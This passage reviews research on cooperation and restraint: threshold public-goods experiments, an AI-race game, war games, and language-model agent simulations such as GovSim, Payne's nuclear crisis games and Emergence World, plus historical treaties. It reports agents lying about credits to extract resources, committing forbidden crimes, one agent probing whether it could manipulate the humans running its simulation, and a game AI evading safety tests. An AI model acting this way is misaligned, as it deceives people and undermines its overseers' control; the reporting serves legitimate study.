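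An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players bought their share, a player who bought none would save €6 but lose €15, so even a selfish player had a reason to contribute.

In other groups the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had bought. Each chip between those numbers lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. The chip also paid every player 5 cents, so it was worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group. A group could buy only 100 cheap chips, and each chip after that cost €1, which was less than its value to the group but more than its value to the buyer.

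When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than promised. When it was unknown, none of the 20 groups avoided it. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold. This was again more than the prediction for selfish players, who would have bought none.

When the players knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

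When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged. When they didn't, groups proposed higher targets (about 166 chips on average instead of 150), but roughly four in five players gave less than they had pledged. More ambitious promises were thus a sign that cooperation was about to fail. This adds to the doubts about company leaders' claims that they would slow down if others did, though a student's pledge in a one-off game is easier to break than a public commitment.

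In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that collective action would succeed only when uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level, which depends on the payoffs. In the game above, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *w* chips, buying one more chip saves the player 15/*w* euros on average and returns 5 cents. The chip costs €1, so it is worth buying only if *w* is below about 16.

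Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that 80 per cent of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups succeeded when the threshold was exactly 150, and 40 per cent succeeded when it lay between 145 and 155. Every group failed when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through could rescue a group. They had 240 people at an Australian university play a game much like Milinski's, in groups of six over ten rounds, but let the players announce targets and pledges. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these learned in the sixth round that the range had narrowed.

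| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions. With ten groups in each version, the difference between three and seven successes could still be due to chance. Even with the precise warning, a group that gave the average of $124 had about a one-in-three chance of falling short, and only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that would have made them safe. Reaching $132 would have cost each player $22 over the whole game.

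Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would become dangerous, so these results seem to be a bad sign for restraint in an AI race. But the dividing line rises with the size of the loss. If missing the threshold in the Magdeburg game had cost €150 instead of €15, the calculation above would put the line at a range of about 158 chips, and each player would have had a reason to buy even under the widest uncertainty in the experiment. A disaster far larger than the cost of preventing it could therefore keep a group cooperating under much greater uncertainty, provided that the players believe in the disaster. Neither experiment raised the loss far enough to test this.

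### Two companies in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play a race online, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

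The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid each player 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

The more often the winner of a race had chosen unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the version, and one who had done so in half of the rounds had half that chance. A setback did not affect the rival, and the loser could not suffer one.

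The next table shows what a player can expect over nine rounds if both stick to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60 per cent | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the other, as in a coordination game, and the outcome is much better when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

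But players can change their choice each round, which undermines mutual safety. Someone who is unsafe once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that single choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points instead of 59, so an unsafe choice at the highest level of risk doesn't prove that a player is reckless.

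Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The team preregistered two predictions, publishing them before collecting any data. The first was that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The second was that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played.

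Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

The team added the 10 per cent version after seeing these results, and its unsafe share was 64 per cent. Lower risk may not explain that figure, because the versions ran one after another, over more than a year, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version, 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version. Once the analysis allowed for nationality, age and sex, the level of risk had no clear effect.

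### What went with unsafe choices

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. This is a reasonable way to find ideas, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence than the results of a test planned in advance, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find a few that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was imitation. In the team's fullest analysis, if a player had just chosen safe and had an even chance of choosing unsafe next, that chance rose to about 65 per cent when the rival had just chosen unsafe. Players responded to each other much as the conditional cooperators did in the public goods game, and a single unsafe choice could set off more.

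Part of this may reflect differences between pairs. If some pairs are more aggressive than others, one player's unsafe choices will tend to go with the other's, even if neither is reacting. The team had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In an analysis of that type, the estimated effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

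The finding in the title is weaker still, and the data do not fully support it. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe to about 57 per cent. An effect this large would arise by chance a little less than 5 per cent of the time in one version of the analysis and 11 per cent of the time in another. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again. In a simpler version, which did not let the effect of position depend on previous choices, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices overall.

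The incentives in the rules, rather than fear, could also explain the unsafe choices. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with little hope of catching up risked almost nothing by being unsafe and gained 1.4 points each round by doing so. Outside the game, a company that lags behind and cuts corners can still cause a disaster.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When players copy success closely, the model predicts almost no unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in the experiment. They got a better match by weakening the copying and adding random changes of strategy. But they designed the model after seeing the data, so the match isn't a test of it.

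The most important limit, which Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, is that each player's risk affected only that player. In the models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ruins both sides. The experiment shows how people race for a prize at their own risk, but not whether they would hold back if their choices could also ruin their rival.

### From students to firms and states

A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting in which researchers found it. Laboratory experiments usually have fewer players than the situations they represent. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to provide what all their members want, unless somebody forces members to contribute or rewards them individually for doing so. Suppose a safety measure costs 15 and brings an industry benefits worth 100. With five equal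 firms, each gets 20 of the benefit and would gain even by paying the whole cost alone, but with ten, each gets only 10 and so waits for the others to pay.

Milinski makes a similar point about his own game. His students knew the problem, had a clear goal and followed simple rules, yet only half of the groups at the highest risk succeeded. He told the news agency IPS that "as groups get larger, cooperation goes down", and that real climate negotiations are far more complicated.

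Cooperation does not depend only on group size. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten did better with a known threshold than Milinski's groups of six, probably in part because they could exchange proposals and pledges. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that a very limited form of communication reversed inaction in groups of 3, 7 and 11 players. On Olson's reasoning, the few companies at the front of AI are better placed to cooperate than the world's countries are on climate. But his small group succeeds because one member can profitably provide the shared benefit alone, and in Gan's model an AI lab that slows down alone achieves little.

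The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real communities instead. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares villages, irrigation societies and fisheries that shared a resource anyone could overuse. Many had managed it for centuries without a government or private owners taking over. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade people to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. In the arrangements that lasted, everyone knew who had the right to use the resource, users helped make the rules, somebody they trusted checked that people kept them, and penalties started small and grew for repeated offences.

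Ostrom's cases support the finding that cooperation lasts when people can see and punish cheating. She also describes communities that failed, usually where several of these features were missing. Her villagers had another advantage over companies and governments racing to build a dangerous technology. They could survive a bad year, see which rule had failed and change it, whereas a catastrophe may leave no chance for a second attempt.

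In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List set out general reasons to doubt that laboratory results hold elsewhere. People in an experiment have volunteered, know that a researcher is watching, play for small sums and can choose only among the options on the screen. Levitt and List thought that these conditions often make people look kinder than they are. In one of List's studies, sports-card dealers rewarded generous buyers with better cards in a laboratory game, but in the real market, dealers with no local reputation to protect mostly did not.

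*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, a 2019 paper by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez, systematically tested whether people's behaviour in such games matches their behaviour elsewhere. The same people played several games, faced real situations in which they could be helpful or generous, and reported how they had behaved in the past. The games did "a poor job" of explaining either kind of behaviour. We can therefore predict little about what a person will do outside a game from how they played it.

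Games can predict behaviour much better when they measure the right motive. Devesh Rustagi and two colleagues played a public goods game in 2010 with members of 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and the conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling against illegal felling. The game closely matched the problem the groups faced in the forest. The researchers also compared whole groups, whereas Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared individuals, whose behaviour on any one occasion depends on many chance events.

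Leaders may differ from students too. In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 people with an average of 21 years' experience in diplomacy, policy or business strategy. The recruits played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. A selfish player would accept any offer above zero, but the experienced negotiators refused low offers more often than students did. In a race, such people might be quicker to punish a rival who cheats and to reject a treaty that seems unfair.

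Firms and states are also organisations, and the players in these experiments didn't have to answer to shareholders, generals or voters. A 2003 review by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups that decide together are more competitive than individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma, partly because they trust other groups less. If that carries over to firms and states, experiments with individual players underestimate how competitively they would treat their rivals.

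### Predicting an outcome or finding what helps

A game's success rate can predict whether real actors will avoid a disaster only if it holds outside the game, and it barely holds from one game to the next. With a known threshold, 50 per cent of Milinski's groups succeeded at the highest risk, compared with 80 to 100 per cent of Barrett and Dannenberg's and 90 per cent of Hurlstone's. Small differences in the rules, above all whether people could communicate, were enough to cause this variation, and a real race differs from these games much more than they differ from one another.

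Barrett and Dannenberg extended their findings from students to countries. They suggested that countries might agree that it is best to limit carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million and still end up above 550, and they thought that a known threshold would very probably make countries cooperate. Their experiment alone cannot support such forecasts, because it gives no reason to think that governments weigh costs and dangers the way students weigh euros.

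The other use is to find which *conditions* help or harm cooperation. This requires only that a change that helps in one setting also tends to help in another. An unknown threshold reduced success in both Magdeburg and Australia, though by different amounts. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared many experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found in 2022 that the two groups usually responded to a change in much the same way, though elites may start from a different level.

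Even the direction of an effect can change between groups, though. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in 16 cities play the public goods game with punishment. In some cities, such as Athens and Muscat, many players punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment, and contributions rose little or not at all. Punishment helps when people agree on who deserves it, and rival states often disagree about that.

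The form of punishment also matters. *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a paper by Irwin for the World Bank, recommends ways for cooperators to punish defectors while continuing to cooperate themselves. In a public goods game without punishment, players can respond to a free rider only by ceasing to give, which hurts everyone who still gives. Similarly, players in the AI race could respond to an unsafe rival only by being unsafe too. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep each other in check by threatening to race for ever, but carrying out that threat would make a disaster more likely for everyone. A fine or the loss of access to computer chips would harm only the offender.

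Experiments can also test the behaviour a modeller gives to simulated actors. A simulated government that never responds to a rival's restraint, or that keeps holding back while its rivals race ahead, behaves unlike most people in these games, and the modeller should explain why.

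## War games and simulated societies of AI agents

Organisers can have players act as governments instead of writing rules for simulated ones. In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play presidents, generals or company heads and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. Researchers have recently begun giving these roles to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Using players partly answers the objection that the modeller scripted the collapse, because the organisers don't know what the players will choose. But the organisers still decide who plays, where the story starts and what follows from each move.

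### AI races around a table

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In each round they choose policies and research projects, and facilitators decide the consequences. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached agreements but found them hard to keep. Computer security mattered a great deal, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

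The AI 2027 team held about 25 exercises while writing its story, and the AI Futures Project now offers to run them for other groups. One player acts for the AIs and draws their goals from a set that includes harmful, harmless and mixed ones.

Two versions of this exercise ended in opposite ways. In one, the American government was competent and deeply worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the organisers gave those qualities to the Chinese government instead, and the AIs won easily. That game began about nine months before superintelligence, and China had less computing power and influence than the United States. It had nothing to offer a leading rival that didn't share its fears, and it could not even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to back its proposal. Each version was played only once, so the players' skill could explain part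 of the difference, and one participant thought that China could have played more boldly.

Such games are useful for finding consequences that nobody planned. Thomas Schelling, who also worked on war games, remarked that no analyst can list the things that would never occur to him. In the game with the worried Chinese government, missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of what remained. The American companies also missed the AI's desire for power, because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided.

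Governments use war games to practise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND game in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Officials can learn something useful from even an unlikely scenario, for example that they don't know who has the authority to shut down a data centre.

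### Why a war game yields no probabilities

We can't estimate how likely a catastrophe is from any of these exercises. An outcome with only a 50 per cent chance will occur in all four runs of a game one time in 16. Rare outcomes are even harder to estimate. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in each game, a series of 43 games will include no disaster about 42 per cent of the time.

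More games would reduce this error but not the larger ones. The players often already work on AI or security, and they may act differently from the ministers they represent. The RAND game begins after the rogue agents have attacked, so even a thousand runs would give no information about whether such an attack will happen.

The organisers also have to make judgements during play, such as how easily an AI can persuade a minister. In the AI Futures exercises, AIs could take over the world by persuasion quite early, and one participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive. If the organisers had made persuasion harder, the same players might have won.

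Players in a war game, like subjects in a laboratory experiment, have little at stake and know they are being watched, which could make them bolder or more cautious than real leaders. The exercises behind AI 2027 could suggest how a committee might argue about slowing down, but they are little help in predicting how a real committee would vote.

### Language models in a shared fishery

Language models can play war games far more often than officials can. Researchers turn a model into an "agent" by describing a situation to it, asking it to choose an action, carrying out that action in a program and telling it the result. The written instructions are called the prompt.

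GovSim, released in 2024, tests whether AI agents can share a resource. In one version, five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, and a group survives if it is still fishing after 12 months.

When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which is 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. After the next month's catch, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 and empty the lake.

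*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced GovSim, reports that only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and that even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication was essential to success, as it probably was for Barrett and Dannenberg's students.

Greed may not be the main reason for these failures. In some runs, the prompt included a sentence telling the agents that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that small models failed without this sentence, while large ones could cooperate with or without it. The sentence gives the agents the result of a calculation, so a model that needs it may be willing to share but unable to work out how much it can safely take. People who depend on a lake for their living are less likely to make that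 mistake.

The survival rate of 54 per cent therefore describes the models of 2024. The reproduction study also tested newer models, and in mixed groups the stronger models led the weaker ones to behave more like them. But more capable models are not always more cooperative. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found in 2025 that models that reason at length before answering contributed less in public goods games than those that answer directly. In later work, including *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents in a commons govern themselves, much as the villagers in Ostrom's lasting commons did.

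### Nuclear crises played by models

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated armed states. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by small changes to the scenario.

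Payne then had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

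The middle columns show the share of games in which a model went at least that far, by choice or by accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

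All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest move they made was a return to the starting positions, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of each scenario. The samples are also small. Each percentage in the table comes from 14 appearances by a model, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single appearance changes the figure by 7 points.

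Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made the models unable to give way. The scoring could also explain part of it. Every game had a winner, so the scoring did little to reward a compromise that left both sides safe, like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

One game shows how simulations can suggest mistakes to look for in real crises. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced more than it did. On the last turn it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose one, which an accident then escalated to all-out war. Gemini, citing the earlier bluffs, had dismissed the warning and predicted a conventional attack. Human leaders could plausibly make the same mistake, though the game can't show how often it happens.

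### Five simulated towns

GovSim and Payne's game limit players to a short list of choices. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much freer simulation, built at the company Emergence AI. Ten agents live for 15 days in a town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Each agent has a memory of past events, a role such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 "tools", which are actions it can ask the program to carry out. Agents have to earn the energy they need to survive. They can change the rules, share out resources or remove one another if 70 per cent of the voters agree.

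The town's rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the designers supplied tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings, with notes prohibiting their use. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The next table combines the paper's results with those in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a shorter account on the company's website.

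| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising when the run ended |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None | 183 | All dead after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 2 | All dead within 7 days |
| All four | 3 of 10 | 352 or 237 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

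(The website gives the higher figure for the mixed town, and the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to the lower one.)

Crime did not decide which of the four towns survived. An agent dies only if it runs out of energy or the others vote to remove it, so violence can't kill anyone directly. The Gemini town could therefore record 683 crimes without losing an agent. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but died because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. The designers' rules also settled the last link in the chain, the failure to recover, because only a vote by living agents can create new ones, and a town that has lost everyone has no one left to vote.

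Emergence AI ran each version "several times" and gives detailed figures for one run of each. Akkil and colleagues say that each town followed the same general course every time, though the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, which is sensible because readers can't tell from one run how much the numbers varied.

Emergence AI's boldest claim is that safe agents can learn unsafe behaviour from others. It bases this on the Claude agents, which committed no crimes in their own town but committed three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The Grok agents changed much more, and in the other direction. Their crime rate fell from 4.6 per cent of actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one.

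Agents on the same model also differed widely. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, two committed 114 and 102 crimes, and the third committed three. With so much variation, one run can't establish that their neighbours caused the change. The variation also casts doubt on the paper's statement that crime depends on the model and not on the agent's role.

The best-checked result is about lying. In every town with confirmed deception, agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down unless somebody sent them some, although the town's accounts showed that they still had credits. An AI program searched the agents' words and actions for deception, and Akkil and colleagues checked its findings against the accounts and other records. The Claude town, which had no crimes, had the most confirmed cases, with 18. In the mixed town, they could confirm only 12 of the program's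 28 accusations. Some of the other 16 were against agents that were telling the truth about somebody else's theft or arson.

### Whether the players resemble people

We can learn about human societies from a simulated one only if its members behave like people in the ways that matter. The four single-model towns had the same rules and roles but very different outcomes. Human society can't resemble all of them, and the simulation doesn't show which one, if any, it does resemble. The choice of model is therefore a structural assumption, and modellers can't inspect it as they can an equation.

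The instructions given to the models also affect the outcome. One sentence about sustainable catches could save a fishery run by small models, and in the comparison with security experts, models reacted strongly to how researchers described the crisis. A collapse under a single prompt is therefore not evidence that a slightly different prompt would produce one too.

Language models also learn from text that includes histories of the Cold War, textbook accounts of overfished lakes and many stories in which society falls apart, so an agent in a failing town may simply be continuing a familiar story. In Payne's games, Gemini's output explicitly appealed to the "rationality of irrationality", a well-known idea from Cold War strategy. Payne reports that the models' behaviour supports the theories of Schelling, Jervis and others, but those theories were very probably in the training data, so behaviour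 that matches them does not confirm them.

Comparing simulated agents with real people could help to separate imitation from insight, but few researchers have done it well. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of this kind of simulation, found that many studies checked only whether the agents' behaviour looked believable. This is a very weak test, because language models are trained to produce believable text. The review concludes that language models may worsen the old problems of agent-based models, since nobody can easily trace why an agent acted as it did.

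The comparisons that exist should make us cautious. Payne notes that his models used nuclear weapons remarkably often by historical standards. His scenarios were extreme, and real leaders facing them might also have gone further than they ever have. Still, anyone who uses these models to represent human leaders needs a good explanation for why the models used nuclear weapons in most games when real leaders have been so restrained since 1945.

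Payne defends the method as long as researchers calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning. He argues that earlier studies mostly used single decisions or very simple payoffs, while his players could build reputations and learn about each other. His games also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Historians rarely get such a complete record. But a model's written reasons may accompany its choice without causing it, and Payne lists this possibility among the things his design is meant to examine.

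The strongest argument for these simulations is that researchers can repeat them easily. They can run language models through the same crisis a hundred times, with and without a deadline, which is impossible with a real cabinet. Changing one sentence and keeping everything else the same would be a proper sensitivity analysis, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for something similar in its title. The nuclear games and the simulated towns have done little of this so far. Even a result that held under every change of wording would only be evidence about language models until somebody compared it with people.

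### Tests of the agents themselves

Some questions can be answered even if the models do not resemble people. A government considering a language model as a crisis adviser needs to know how that model behaves in a crisis. Never recommending a concession would be a serious fault in an adviser, whatever a human leader would do. Similarly, a company that plans to let AI agents trade with each other should know that some agents lie about what they own.

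The designers of Emergence World needed the forbidden tools to test whether an agent obeys a rule when it could break it. The Claude agents in their own town passed this test for the three listed crimes, and the Gemini agents failed it hundreds of times. The tools are a flaw when the simulation is used as evidence about human society, because the number of fires depends on how easy the designers made it to start one.

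Akkil and colleagues recommend a separate check that blocks a forbidden action before the program carries it out. Such a check on the arson tool would reduce the number of fires to zero, even if every agent still tried to start them. It would do less to prevent lying, since agents can lie in ordinary messages.

These results apply most directly to the same models in similar settings. Akkil and colleagues used the cheaper versions of each company's models, because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and they say that the flagship versions may behave differently. Agents may also treat a simulation as a game. Emergence AI reports that some of its agents showed awareness of the simulation's limits, and that one began testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate the humans running the simulation. An agent that thinks the town is fictional might burn down a building there but not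 a real one, or might behave well only because it knows that someone is watching.

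## What history shows about restraint and collective failure

In laboratory games and language-model simulations, little is at stake when a shared resource runs out. Governments and companies have faced similar choices with far more at stake, and their record is mixed. They stopped most of the damage to the ozone layer, and most states have gone without nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, and the world emits much more carbon dioxide than it did when governments first promised to prevent dangerous warming.

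### Four attempts at restraint

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

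Cutting CFCs was an easier choice than most. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone supplying about a quarter, and they could develop substitutes. American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and prevent more than $1 trillion of harm, mainly from skin cancer, even if no other country cut its own CFCs. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting was the better choice whatever other countries did. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so they had less to gain by refusing to join.

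Scientists can detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. Other teams traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within about two years.

Nuclear weapons offered states a much larger advantage. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded, there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested one device. There are nine today. Around 30 states have explored or pursued nuclear weapons, so most gave up. South Africa dismantled six bombs it had already built.

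The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contributed to this restraint by placing civilian nuclear plants under inspection. Alliances probably helped too, because a state gains less from having its own bomb if a superpower has promised to defend it. Many states abstained from building nuclear weapons, but the superpowers raced each other to build more, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

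The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs that act slowly and are hard to control. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

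Climate change shows that countries may not restrain themselves even when they can see what others are doing. Anyone can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, yet the world's yearly emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since governments signed the first climate convention in 1992. Each country gains immediately from cheap energy, while most of the harm falls on other countries and later generations. For decades, the alternatives to fossil fuels also cost more. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, and the warming that researchers project for 2100 under existing policies has fallen from nearly 4 °C before the Paris Agreement of 2015 to about 3 °C.

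### Which features went with restraint

The table compares the four cases. Some entries are matters of judgement, and another historian might fill them in differently.

| | CFCs | Spread of nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | A few companies and their governments | About 30 interested states | A few large military powers | Nearly every country |
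| Gain from defecting | Small | Large for a threatened state | Small in American eyes, large in Soviet ones | Large |
| Visibility of defection | High | Fairly high, with inspections | Very low | High |
| Substitutes | Good | Alliances | Nuclear weapons | Poor until the 2010s |
| Certainty of harm | High by the late 1980s | High | High, but hard to control | High in outline, delayed |
| Result | Nearly complete restraint | Most states abstained | Most complied, a superpower cheated | Late and partial |

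Restraint went furthest where defecting gained little and good substitutes were available. Being able to see defection helped, as in the villages Ostrom studied, but did little when the private gain was large. Certainty about the harm doesn't explain the differences well either, since governments have agreed for decades that climate change is dangerous.

Four cases are too few to establish this pattern. If each of the five features is simply present or absent, they can combine in 32 ways, and the four cases cover at most four of them. CFCs had nearly every favourable feature, so nobody can tell from this case which ones were necessary. People also judge features such as "gain from defecting" after they know the outcome, so they may be inclined to call the gain small wherever restraint succeeded.

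It is also uncertain whether cheap substitutes led to restraint or the reverse. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes for CFCs in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and revived it when a treaty looked likely. The expectation of restraint therefore helped to create the substitutes that made restraint cheap. A modeller who assumed a fixed cost of stopping would miss this effect and overestimate how hard the race was to end.

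### When a forecast prevents its own disaster

The Montreal Protocol prevented the disaster, so nobody could observe whether the warnings had been right. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the treaty. It linked a model of the atmosphere's chemistry to one of its winds and temperatures, and let the production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3 per cent a year. In this "world avoided", global ozone was 17 per cent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 per cent below it by 2065. Seasonal losses near the poles became permanent. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the summers of the northern mid-latitudes.

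In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then unexpectedly fell almost to zero within five years. The air there had become cold enough for the fast reactions that now occur only near the poles. The collapse followed from the chemistry in the model, and nobody had written it in as an assumption.

The growth rate, by contrast, was an assumption. At 3 per cent a year from 1974, production in 2065 is almost 15 times the starting level, but at 1 per cent it is two and a half times that level. The model also leaves out some physical effects. For example, CFCs trap heat, but all-geo's *It's official* notes that the simulation did not let them warm the sea surface.

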